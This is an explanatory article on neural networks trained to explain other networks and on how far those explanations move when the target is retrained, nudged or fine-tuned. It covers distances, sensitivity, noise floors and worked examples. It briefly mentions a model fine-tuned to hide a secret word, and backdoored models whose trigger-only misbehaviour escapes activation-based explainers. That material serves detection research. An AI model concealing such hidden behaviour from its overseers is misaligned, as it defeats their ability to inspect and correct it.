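# Using one neural network to explain another, and how the explanations change when the explained network changes slightly

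## What it means for one network to explain another

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a probability of default, through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The numbers it multiplies by and adds are its parameters, or weights. Training starts with random values for these and adjusts them in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. The finished network may predict well and still be impossible to understand by reading its parameters. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a common image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations per image. One response is to train a second network whose output describes the first. The first is called the target network, and the second is called the explainer.

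It is less obvious than it sounds what such a description should describe. A very small network is enough to show why.

### The function and the parameters

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Each hidden unit multiplies x by its own weight w and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is the sum of the two results, weighted by v₁ and v₂. (Most networks also add a constant at each unit, which this example omits.) With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1, the network computes the absolute value of x. For the input 3, its hidden units produce 3 and 0. These intermediate numbers, called activations, depend on the input, while the parameters stay fixed.

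| Network | w₁, w₂ | v₁, v₂ | Activations at x = 3 | Function | Distance from A's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | absolute value of x | 0 |
| B (units swapped) | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | absolute value of x | 2.83 |
| C (one unit rescaled) | 2, −1 | 0.5, 1 | 6, 0 | absolute value of x | 1.12 |
| D (one weight nudged) | 1.1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3.3, 0 | 1.1x if x is positive, −x if negative | 0.10 |

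Networks A, B and C compute exactly the same function. D computes a different one, even though its parameters are much closer to A's than those of B or C are, so the distance between two networks' parameters is a poor guide to how much their functions differ.

Large networks have the same property on a larger scale. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an invariance as a transformation ρ of the parameters θ such that f(ρ(θ); x) = f(θ; x) for every input x. One example is reordering the hidden units of a layer together with their connections, and a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. The common LoRA type of adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a large model's weights to adjust it to a new task with little computation. Infinitely many pairs give the same product, so *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every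 adapter to one standard form before a network processes it.

An explanation can therefore be about the function or about the parameters. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (2024) calls an account of how a network relates input to output "functional" and an account of the mechanism that does it "mechanistic". "The network drops the sign of its input" is functional, and it is true of A, B and C. "The first hidden unit handles positive inputs" is mechanistic, and it is true of A but false of B. Gilpin and colleagues add that the full list of a network's parameters and operations is always a complete explanation. No person can use that list, so every readable explanation gives up some completeness.

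### What an explainer reads and what it writes

Formally, an explainer is a mapping. In *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024) write it as I: Θ_λ → Θ_g, from the parameters of a target network λ to the parameters of a readable stand-in g. More generally, the input can be any record of the target and the output any description of it, and whoever builds the explainer has to choose both.

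A network's weights are the fullest record of it, since they determine its output for every possible input. *xRAI* (Bartelt, Marton and Stuckenschmidt, 2020) trains a second network to turn a target network's weights into a formula. This design was later named Interpretation Net, or I-Net, and Marton and colleagues adapted it to produce decision trees, which are chains of simple tests on the input features. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (Thurnherr and Riesen, 2024) produces programs instead. It uses a compiler that turns code in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and trains a network to reverse the process. The network recovered the original code exactly in more than 30% of tests, and more than 70% of its programs computed the right function. Some programs therefore differed from the original code but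 computed the same function, a difference like the one between A and B, but between descriptions.

A network can also describe another network's weights in plain English. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model to answer questions such as "Does this model have dead neurons?" from the raw weights of transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Models of practical size have far too many weights for this, so other methods use only the weight changes from fine-tuning. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model answer questions about its own weight changes. *LoRAcles* are language models that take adapters for models of 14 and 70 billion parameters as input, though they are prone to hallucination.

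Activations are a smaller record and tie the explanation to particular inputs. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* (2020), a shallow network reads some of the target's hidden layers and scores a set of learned attributes. An activation oracle answers questions in text. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues show one naming the secret word, "tree", in a model fine-tuned to hint at the word without saying it. The natural language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) turns an activation into a text description without needing a question. Kabra and colleagues object that all such methods are reactive. If a model misbehaves only when a secret trigger appears, its activations on ordinary inputs may show no sign of this.

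An explainer with access only to inputs and outputs cannot tell A from B, which is a strength if the function is what matters. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert, 2021) trains a network to produce Shapley values, a form of attribution that divides an output among the input features according to how much each contributes across all combinations of the others. Other methods fit a new substitute model to each target network's outputs. *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) uses a tree, and *Closed-Form Interpretation* uses a formula evolved by a genetic algorithm.

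| Reads | Formula | Tree | Program | Attribution or other scores | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Bartelt and colleagues | Marton and colleagues | Thurnherr and Riesen | – | Kabra and colleagues; *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*; *LoRAcles* |
| Activations | – | – | – | *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation* | Karvonen and colleagues; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
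| Inputs and outputs | *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (new search for each target) | *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (new fit for each target) | – | Jethani and colleagues | – |

### Why train a network for the job

The main reason to explain one network with another is to save computation. An exact Shapley calculation needs a number of model evaluations that grows exponentially with the number of features, and twenty features already have over a million combinations. FastSHAP trains a network once, then uses it to estimate the values for each input in a single forward pass, which is orders of magnitude faster than methods that start again for every input. The University of Mannheim's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* project gives the same reason for using I-Nets. A network that keeps learning from a stream of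 data may need a new explanation every time it changes, and searching for each one would be too slow.

FastSHAP's single training run produces an explainer for one target network and saves work on each new input, while an I-Net's covers a whole family of networks and saves work on each new network. That makes an I-Net the natural candidate for anyone who retrains often, but it needs many networks to learn from. Kabra and colleagues generated about 4,400 small transformers to train their question-answering model, and *LoRAcles* used up to 100,000 adapters.

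*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tests an approach that would take less effort: giving the weights to a general-purpose language model and asking it to explain them. Without fine-tuning or tools, the model did local arithmetic well but showed no sign of tracing how information flows through the target network. The names it gave for the classes a target could recognise seemed to come largely from its prior knowledge of public datasets.

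### Fidelity

A formula, a tree or a program can run on the same inputs as the target, so anyone can count how often the two agree. That is fidelity. For a classifier f, a stand-in g and M test inputs,

fidelity = (number of inputs xⱼ with g(xⱼ) = f(xⱼ)) / M.

When the output is a number instead of a class, the average gap between f(x) and g(x) measures how closely they agree, and a smaller gap is better.

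How closely an explanation appears to match a network depends on the test inputs. Marton and colleagues took a network that predicts credit card default and, treating the bank's data as unavailable, fitted a tree to the network's predictions for randomly generated clients. The tree matched the network on 82.7% of the generated clients but only 25.3% of the held-out real clients, almost all of whom it sent to a single leaf labelled "Default". Someone without the real data could have measured only the first figure. The I-Net's tree reached 75.8% on real data, but about 78% of the real clients did not default, so a tree that always predicted "No Default" might not have done much worse.

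Fidelity is also different from accuracy, because it measures how closely an explanation matches the network rather than the world. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports that a linear stand-in for a network trained on medical insurance costs matched the network closely but predicted the actual costs less well. Fidelity can't be measured this way for an explanation written in English, because the text can't be run on inputs to produce predictions. The natural language autoencoder instead uses a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes the score as the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original.

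### Four small changes to a target

"The network changed slightly" can mean several things, and they do not affect an explanation in the same way.

A direct nudge adds a small amount to some of the weights, without any further training. This shifts the outputs a little. Network D is an example.

Retraining a network with a new seed means training it again from scratch. The seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The architecture and data stay the same, but the new parameters need not match the old ones unit by unit, even if the two networks behave alike.

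Retraining on slightly different data also means training from scratch, but here the change in data can itself lead the network to learn a different function. For example, a bank might delete a hundred clients' records and retrain its network. If it also changes the random seed, it cannot tell which change altered the explanation.

Fine-tuning continues training from a network's finished weights on a small amount of new data. The weights may change only slightly while the behaviour changes a lot, as intended. Fine-tuning produced the model with the secret word.

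### Twin networks

A small change to a network can grow if training continues afterwards. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how much it grows in *The Butterfly Effect*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, added a small perturbation to one copy, and trained both to the end with the same examples in the same order and the same random distortions of the data. Without a perturbation, the two copies ended up identical, so any difference at the end was caused by the perturbation.

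Their main measure was the loss barrier. The loss ℓ is the error score that training pushes down. For twins with final weights θ and θ′, the barrier is the largest value, over mixing proportions α between 0 and 1, of

ℓ(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1−α)ℓ(θ′).

If the barrier is near zero, the twins are in the same low-loss region, and averaging their weights gives a network that works about as well as either. A high barrier means they have reached separate solutions.

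The first target was ResNet-20, a small image classifier trained from random weights to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. A perturbation of 0.01% of the size of the starting weights, applied at the beginning of training, produced large barriers. Changing a single weight was enough, even though that change is smaller than the noise from the hardware's arithmetic. The same perturbations had far less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only perturbations of 10% left any barrier. A wider, shallower network with a slower start to training was more stable, but it also diverged when perturbed at the very beginning.

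The split would be harmless if the twins differed only in the order of their hidden units, as in network B. Kwok and colleagues looked for a reordering that would lower the barriers between the twins and did not find one, though they grant that a better search might. But the twins' internal representations also differed on a measure that ignores the order of the units, so the differences are probably more than a reordering.

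Pre-trained networks were much more stable. Kwok and colleagues pre-trained ResNet-50, a larger classifier, on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, then did the reverse. When they perturbed networks from late in pre-training, perturbations of up to 1% left barriers of 0.01 or less, and larger barriers appeared only at about 10%. The twins' weights still drifted apart. In the move from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the final distance between twins was about 39 after a perturbation of 0.001% and about 40 after one of 1%. An explainer that reads weights would therefore receive quite different inputs for two networks in the same valley.

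More pre-training did not always improve stability. Among the copies of the language model MultiBERT saved throughout its training, the one with the longest pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the five fine-tuning tasks. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, also became less stable with longer pre-training on school mathematics problems.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments from a random start, average test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% in every training setup. Similar accuracy does not make the twins the same function. Two networks that are each wrong on 11% of images may be wrong on the same images, or on entirely different ones, in which case they disagree on 22% of the test images. Neither accuracy nor the barrier is enough to tell which is the case. Kwok and colleagues note that even networks with no barrier between them can differ on individual examples.

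An explanation of a network's parameters should change when the parameters change. An explanation of its function should be stable, meaning that it stays the same while the function does, and responsive, meaning that it changes when the function changes in a way that matters. Retraining tends to fall between these cases because it can produce a different network with nearly the same behaviour, which leaves open whether the explanation should change.

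## Measuring how far an explanation moves

Suppose a bank retrains its credit network and the explanation changes from "low income leads to default" to "short employment leads to default". The new network may compute a different function. It may instead compute the same function with different weights, and the explanation reflects a difference that affects no client. Or the explainer may give a slightly different answer every time it runs. To tell these cases apart, the bank has to measure how much the network changed, how much the explanation changed, and how much the explanation varies when the explainer is rerun on the same network.

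### Three distances

For two networks with the same architecture and parameters θ and θ′, the parameter distance is the ordinary straight-line distance:

d_P = √( Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)² )

The function distance is the average difference between their outputs on N chosen inputs:

d_F = (1/N) Σⱼ |f(xⱼ) − f′(xⱼ)|

The explanation distance, d_E, has to take a different form for formulas, trees, scores and text.

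*Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) uses "function space distance" to mean the average discrepancy between two networks' outputs. *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording, 2018) averages the squared differences instead, and found that a few hundred examples usually give an estimate within a few percent. A simpler measure for classifiers is the number of examples that two networks label differently, which is one of the comparisons in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019).

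A function distance means little without the inputs it was measured on. Networks A and D from the earlier table differ only in their slope for positive x, which is 1 for A and 1.1 for D. The distance between them is 0 on inputs from −1 to 0, 0.05 on inputs from 0 to 1, and 0.025 on inputs from −1 to 1.

*Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that if a network's output changes by at most L per unit of parameter change, the function distance is at most L times the parameter distance. In a deep network, L may be so large that this bound is useless. A small function distance does not imply a small parameter distance, as network B's swapped units showed.

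### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of an explainer is the change in its explanation divided by the change in the target's function:

sensitivity = d_E / max(d_F, ε)

The small positive number ε prevents division by zero when the two functions are identical. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues use a ratio of this kind in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), but they change the input instead of the network. They divide the percentage change in the attribution scores by the change in the network's raw outputs. Their argument also applies when the network changes. An explanation should change when the network's behaviour does, so a large change in the explanation is a fault only if the behaviour hardly changed.

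Dividing by parameter distance would be easier because it needs no test inputs, but the result depends on which parameters the network uses to compute its function. For example, an explainer that reports the two slopes of a small network might report (−1, 1) for A and (−1, 1.1) for D. Rescaling D's first unit so that w₁ = 11 and v₁ = 0.1 gives a network, D′, that computes exactly the same function as D and gets the same explanation.

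| Change | d_E | d_P | d_F | d_E / d_P | d_E / d_F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 1 | 4 |
| A to D′ | 0.1 | 10.04 | 0.025 | 0.01 | 4 |

When measured against parameter distance, the explainer looks a hundred times steadier in the second row, although the functions and explanations are the same in both rows. Parameter distance can also hide a real fault. If an explainer described A and B differently, its answer would be changing for no functional reason. Sensitivity measured against function distance would then be limited only by ε, because the function distance between A and B is zero. The parameter distance is 2.83, so the same fault would look modest when measured against it.

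The problem also occurs in trained networks. Benjamin and colleagues followed an image classifier through training and found that a given parameter change altered the function more in early epochs (passes through the data) than in late ones. For most of training, the parameter distance between successive epochs was negatively correlated with the function distance. Dividing by parameter distance would therefore make an explainer that tracked the function perfectly seem more stable as training went on.

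A weakness of the ratio is that its size depends on the units of both distances. Two explainers are comparable only if they share the same d_E, d_F and test inputs, and it is safer to report the numerator and denominator as well. Tan avoids units in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* by using ranks. The method switches off random groups of weights, scores each group by its effect on the prediction and by its effect on the explanation, and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. However, switching off whole groups of weights is a much bigger change than a nudge, so a good result doesn't guarantee good behaviour under small changes.

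### Stability and responsiveness

Stability requires d_E to stay small whenever d_F is below some tolerance, and responsiveness requires d_E to be clearly larger whenever the functions differ in a way that matters. The tolerance and the differences that matter depend on how the network is used and can't be derived mathematically. A bank might ignore a shift of 0.1 percentage points in everyone's predicted risk but care a great deal if the same shift moved some clients across the rejection threshold.

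An explainer can easily meet the first demand alone by writing "absolute value of x" whatever network it receives. Its explanation distance is always zero, so its sensitivity is zero and it is perfectly stable. It is right about A, B and C and nearly right about D. But it is completely unresponsive, and would write the same thing for a network that outputs 0 everywhere.

The same loophole exists when the input changes instead of the network. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines max-sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a radius r. A constant explanation minimises this measure, so the paper pairs it with infidelity, the average squared gap between the output change that the attribution scores imply for a perturbed input and the change that actually occurs. In most of the paper's tests,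 averaging explanations over nearby inputs lowered both measures, so steadier explanations need not be less faithful. But low sensitivity is not evidence of a good explanation unless fidelity or responsiveness is also checked.

### A distance for each kind of explanation

Two formulas can differ in their values or in their terms. The value distance is the average gap between their outputs on the test inputs, as in d_F. The term distance is the fraction of all their distinct terms that appear in only one of the formulas. Both formulas need to be in the same form before their terms are compared, since (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 look different but are equal.

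A practical measure of the distance between two decision trees is the share of inputs on which their predictions differ. Comparing their structures can mislead, because a tree that rejects clients with an income below 20,000 and debts above 5,000 makes the same predictions whether it tests income or debt first. But if the bank uses the path through the tree to explain a rejection, the order of the tests may matter to a client, and the bank should report how often the first test changes.

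Attributions are usually compared by rank. With n features and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the change in feature i's rank. Top-k overlap is the number of features that appear in the top k of both lists, divided by k. Say the scores are 0.50 for income, 0.30 for debt, 0.11 for age and 0.09 for postcode. If age and postcode swap scores, ρ falls from 1 to 0.8 and the top feature is unchanged. If income and debt swap instead, ρ again falls to 0.8, but now the top-1 overlap is 0. Most readers would care more about the second swap, which is a reason to report both measures. Neither registers a change in the size of the scores that leaves their order alone.

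Comparing every pair of retrained copies takes a lot of computation when there are many copies. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, compare two alternatives for explanations that give each word a score. The first is a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variance of the average scores across words (the signal) by the average variance of each word's score across copies (the noise). The second is the correlation between each copy's scores and the mean explanation. If two copies swap the scores of some words, the correlation drops but the ratio can stay the same, whereas adding 0.2 to every score in one copy changes the noise but not the correlation. The paper recommends the correlation for comparing many settings, together with box plots to show which words vary.

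Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used this correlation on a simple task. They fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model with different seeds, selected copies with equivalent accuracy, and explained only texts on which all the selected copies predicted the same label. When one class of sentences contained "John" and the other "James", the explanations were almost perfectly stable. When a random word replaced "James", so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class, the correlation for that class was around 0.7, compared with around 0 expected for random explanations. Both versions of the task allowed perfect accuracy, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Copies that predict the same label can still assign it different probabilities, so their function distance is not necessarily zero.

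For text, counting shared words is a poor measure, since a paraphrase shares few and a "not" changes only one. A better measure is the change in what a reader would predict. Give a reader explanation e and ask for the probability rₑ(x) that the target answers "yes" to question x. Then do the same with explanation e′, using a fresh reader. The distance is

d_E = (1/N) Σⱼ |rₑ(xⱼ) − rₑ′(xⱼ)|.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) provides most of the tools needed for this measurement, although it was designed to test how well explanations help a reader predict a language model's answers. The reader is GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. It is given ten example questions with the target model's answers and explanations, then predicts the probability that the target will answer "yes" to new questions. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so knowing the subject isn't enough to predict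 the target. *ALMANACS* scores the predictions by average absolute difference, rank correlation and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident errors heavily.

None of the four types of explanation that Mills and colleagues tested consistently improved GPT-4's predictions over a control with no explanations. When this method measures the distance between explanations, two contradictory texts will have a distance of zero if the model reading them ignores them. GPT-4's predictions did improve when it received explanations known to be true, so it was able to use good ones. A distance for text needs both controls, one with no explanations and one with explanations known to be true.

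### Two formulas for nearly the same curve

On the interval from 0 to 1, compare

x³ and q(x) = 1.5x² − 0.5625x + 0.03125.

They never differ by more than 1/32, or 0.03125, although they have no term in common. The bound comes from the Chebyshev polynomials, a family defined by Tₙ(cos θ) = cos nθ. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so Tₙ(u) does too when u is between −1 and 1. The third member is T₃(u) = 4u³ − 3u. To move it to the interval from 0 to 1, substitute u = 2x − 1, which gives the shifted polynomial

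T₃*(x) = T₃(2x − 1) = 32x³ − 48x² + 18x − 1.

Dividing by 32 gives x³ − 1.5x² + 0.5625x − 0.03125, which equals x³ − q(x). Since T₃* stays between −1 and 1, the gap stays between −1/32 and 1/32. It reaches those limits at x = 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, with alternating signs. The documentation of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, gives T₃*(0.75) = −1, which is a useful check.

No other quadratic comes closer to x³ on this interval. If one did, its difference from q would alternate in sign at those four points and so cross zero three times, which a nonzero quadratic can't do.

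The distances disagree sharply about this pair:

| Distance on 0 to 1 | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest gap between outputs | 0.031 |
| Average gap between outputs (d_F) | 0.020 |
| Term distance | 1, the maximum |
| Parameter distance, if the target is a cubic with four adjustable coefficients | 1.89 |

If an explainer produced x³ before retraining and the quadratic q(x) afterwards, someone using the formula to predict outputs for x between 0 and 1 would hardly notice the change, but someone who had reported the cubic term as a discovery about the network would have to withdraw that claim. The formulas also diverge outside the interval. At x = 2, the cubic gives 8 and the quadratic about 4.9.

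### Why some small change must flip the description

Now blend the two curves:

f_t(x) = (1 − t)x³ + t·q(x), with t running from 0 to 1.

The largest gap between f_t and the cubic is t/32, and between f_t and the quadratic it is (1 − t)/32. An explainer that must choose the closer of these two formulas therefore switches from the cubic to the quadratic at t = 0.5. Moving t from 0.499 to 0.501 changes the function by at most about 0.00006 anywhere on the interval, but the term distance jumps from 0 to 1.

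A better rule for choosing an explanation wouldn't remove the jump. The jump occurs with any explainer whose possible outputs are separate items, such as trees, English sentences or formulas with rounded coefficients. If the explainer describes two functions, f and g, differently, and a continuous path of functions leads from f to g, then the description must change somewhere along the path. Such a path always exists between networks with the same architecture, because moving the weights in a straight line from one network's values to the other's changes the output continuously, given the usual building blocks. Along the path from f, there is a point where the initial stretch with f's description ends. Every neighbourhood of that point, however small, contains functions with the old description and functions with a different one, so an arbitrarily small change to the target can change the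 description there.

A continuous map from a connected space to a discrete set must be constant. If an explainer picks from a discrete set of descriptions, its output must therefore jump somewhere along a continuous path of functions, unless it gives every function on the path the same description. An explainer that does that fails the test of responsiveness. Attribution scores are numbers, so they can change continuously, but a ranking made from them can only change in jumps.

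The argument doesn't establish how many such boundaries there are, or how often retraining takes a network across one. Flips are most likely where two descriptions fit about equally well, for example when two input features are strongly correlated. A flip can also be large by one measure and small by another, as when the switch from cubic to quadratic changes every term but barely changes the values.

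Probabilities soften the jump. Instead of choosing one formula, the explainer can give each a probability that depends on how well it fits. Let e₁ and e₂ be the largest errors of the cubic and the quadratic, and set

p(cubic) = 1 / (1 + exp((e₁ − e₂)/0.005)).

At t = 0 this gives the cubic a probability of 0.998. Between t = 0.499 and t = 0.501, that probability falls only from 0.503 to 0.497. The explanation is now a pair of probabilities, which still changes along the whole path, but does so smoothly. Printing only the more likely formula brings the jump back. Drawing a formula at random according to the probabilities replaces the jump with noise, since two draws for the same target would disagree about half the time near t = 0.5.

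Another option is to return a set of answers. *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (2024) replaces the usual rule of picking the highest-scoring label with one that can return several labels when the scores are close. *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax* (2024) applies the idea to choosing among models. It counts a selection as stable if the sets selected before and after dropping one random observation from the data nearly always overlap. On the blended curves, such a rule could return the cubic alone, then both formulas, then the quadratic alone. Each set would overlap with the next, and getting both formulas near the middle of the blend would show the reader that the choice was close.

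### The noise floor

Attributing a changed explanation to the target requires knowing the noise floor, which is how much explanations change when the target doesn't. For a trained explainer, this noise has two sources. Some explainers use random samples, so their explanations differ from run to run. Others, such as an I-Net, always produce the same explanation for the same weights, but retraining the I-Net with another seed may produce a different one.

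Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measured the noise from rerunning. They took fixed models and ran each attribution method 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. This gives every feature a distribution of scores instead of a single one. For two features with score distributions p and q, they compute

d(p, q) = 1 − (area under the smaller of the two curves) / (area under the larger of the two),

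which is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if the top k features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold. A bank could then report the first three reasons for a rejection and leave out the fourth and fifth, whose order is chance.

SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, gave practically identical scores on every run for two datasets. DiCE, which searches for small input changes that would alter the prediction, gave close to random scores on one dataset. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), SHAP is deterministic for logistic regression, so its noise floor is zero and any variation in its explanations must come from the models. A noise floor of zero doesn't show that the explanations are right, since an explainer that always gives the same output has one too.

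*AtomEx* (2026) has a good design for measuring noise from retraining the explainer. It uses three seeds to train three readable stand-ins for an image classifier, each of which divides the relevant pixels into groups. All three matched the classifier's decisions at least 97% of the time, on a measure that weights both classes equally, but they could have done so using different groups. Of the pixels that two stand-ins both marked as evidence, 73% fell in matching groups for beagles and 87% for school buses. As a control, *AtomEx* also compared one stand-in's explanation with another's explanation of a different image, and the matches fell to 29% and 35%. An explainer that gave every image the same explanation would have scored the same in both comparisons.

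*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) warns that a standard deviation from three seeds gives only the order of magnitude of the noise, not a calibrated interval. If the values follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to about six times it with three seeds, and from about 0.7 to 1.8 times it with ten.

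The noise floor also affects sensitivity, the ratio of explanation distance to function distance. If an explanation varies by 2 points when the target is unchanged, and two targets differ by only 0.001, the ratio is 2,000 even for an explainer that cannot detect the difference between them. The explanation distance should therefore exceed the noise floor before anyone computes the ratio.

### Crossing target seeds with explainer seeds

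A crossed design separates variation due to the target from variation due to the explainer. Researchers train the target with several seeds, train or run the explainer with several seeds, and apply every explainer to every target. The following invented numbers are the importance, in points out of 100, that an explanation gives to income for the same client.

| Invented data | Explainer seed 1 | Explainer seed 2 | Explainer seed 3 | Average |
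|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target seed 1 | 29 | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| Target seed 2 | 37 | 40 | 43 | 40 |
| Target seed 3 | 48 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| Average | 38 | 40 | 42 | 40 |

If each seed only added or subtracted a fixed amount, every cell would equal its row average plus its column average minus 40. The top left cell would be 30 + 38 − 40 = 28, but it is 29, which leaves a remainder of 1. The squares of all nine remainders add up to 6. Dividing by (3 − 1)(3 − 1) = 4 gives a leftover variance of 1.5.

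The row averages 30, 40 and 50 have a variance of 100. Because each average covers three cells, chance adds a third of the leftover variance to that figure, which is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves 99.5 as the target seed's own variance. By the same calculation, the explainer seed's variance is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Target seed | 99.5 | 95% |
| Explainer seed | 3.5 | 3% |
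| Leftover | 1.5 | 1% |

The noise floor is √(3.5 + 1.5), or about 2.2 points, so the explainer's noise does not account for the 20-point difference between target seeds 1 and 3. The function distance between those targets determines whether the difference is a fault. The explainer is unstable if the targets give nearly identical outputs on the inputs that matter, and responsive if they use income differently. The leftover variation combines noise between runs with unusual explanations from particular pairings of explainer and target. Running each pairing twice would separate the two.

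Published studies more often vary one seed at a time, and their results differ. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared five model seeds with five explainer seeds on predictions about students and found that the model seed affected the explanations far more. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) generally found the same for two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, but the explainer's seed caused more disagreement on two larger ones. A noise floor measured on one dataset is therefore a poor estimate of the noise floor on another. Unlike the crossed table, varying one seed at a time also can't show whether an explainer's noise is worse on some targets than on others.

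Seeds may not be the main source of variation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) splits the variance in quality scores for text explanations of two language models, using four scoring methods. The explainer accounted for 5% to 11% of the variance in every case, and the choice of text corpus for 23% to 60%. For one model and one scoring method, paraphrasing accounted for 57%. These scores measure the quality of explanations rather than the distance between them, but the results suggest that anyone measuring text explanations should test each seed with each corpus and wording, or at least hold the corpus and wording fixed.

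## Training a network to turn weights into a formula, a tree or a program

An I-Net is an ordinary neural network whose training examples are small trained networks, each flattened into a list of its weights. It outputs another list of numbers, which a fixed rule turns into a formula or a decision tree. Once trained, the I-Net explains a new target network in a single pass, without the target's data. The main difficulties are producing enough networks for it to learn from and deciding which explanations its training should reward.

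### Making the training networks

An I-Net needs thousands of networks with the same architecture, far more than a bank or hospital is likely to have, so researchers make them artificially. Marton, Lüdtke and Bartelt (2022), in *Explanations for Neural Networks by Neural Networks*, did this for polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3x²y. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random polynomial with coefficients between −1 and 1.
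2. Draw 5,000 random inputs between 0 and 1 and calculate the polynomial's value for each.
3. Train a small network on these examples.
4. Save the network's weights and start again with a new polynomial.
5. When there are enough networks, train the I-Net on their weights.

They made 45,000 networks for each of three problem sizes. The polynomials had 5, 10 or 15 input features, the same number of terms, and a maximum degree of three. A target network with 5 features had 25 hidden units and 176 parameters, and one with 15 features had 75 hidden units and 1,276 parameters. Even the I-Net for the smallest targets had more than ten million parameters. Nobody could check an explainer that large by reading its weights, so the only practical way to judge it is to test its explanations.

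The list of weights must have a fixed length, so each I-Net works for only one architecture. A bank can keep its I-Net when it retrains or fine-tunes a credit network with the same architecture, but if it adds a feature to the network, it needs a new I-Net and a new set of training networks.

### Writing a polynomial as a list of numbers

A polynomial in x and y of degree at most three can have ten terms: x³, x²y, x², xy², xy, x, y³, y², y and 1. With n variables and a maximum degree of d, the number of possible terms is (n + d)! / (n! d!). For d = 3, this is 286 terms with ten variables and 816 with fifteen.

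The simplest encoding has one output for each possible term. With the terms in the order above, 3x³ − 5xy² − 4 becomes

(3, 0, 0, −5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −4).

Bartelt and colleagues used an encoding of this kind in 2020. Its weakness is that a network rarely outputs exactly zero, so the I-Net would produce ten terms instead of three, most of them with small coefficients. With ten variables, it would produce 286 terms.

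The 2022 version fixes the number of terms in advance. For each term, the I-Net outputs a coefficient and a choice from the list. The same polynomial becomes

coefficients (3, −5, −4), terms (0, 3, 9),

where the second list gives positions in the order above, counted from zero. The I-Net makes each choice with a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

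pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

For a polynomial with ten variables and ten terms, this encoding takes 10 coefficients and 10 × 286 probabilities, or 2,870 outputs in total, about ten times as many as the simple encoding. The advantage is that the formula can never have more than ten terms, but it will usually have all ten, even when two would describe the network well.

### What the network was meant to learn

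The loss that an I-Net minimises in training determines what its explanations describe. Let f be the target network, g* the function that generated the target's training data, and g the explanation. The 2020 and 2022 losses for polynomials, averaged over M inputs, are

2020: (1/M) Σⱼ |g*(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ)|

2022: (1/M) Σⱼ |f(xⱼ) − g(xⱼ)|

and training averages each of them over all the target networks. The 2020 loss compares the explanation with the function that the target was meant to learn. The 2022 loss compares it with the function that the target computes.

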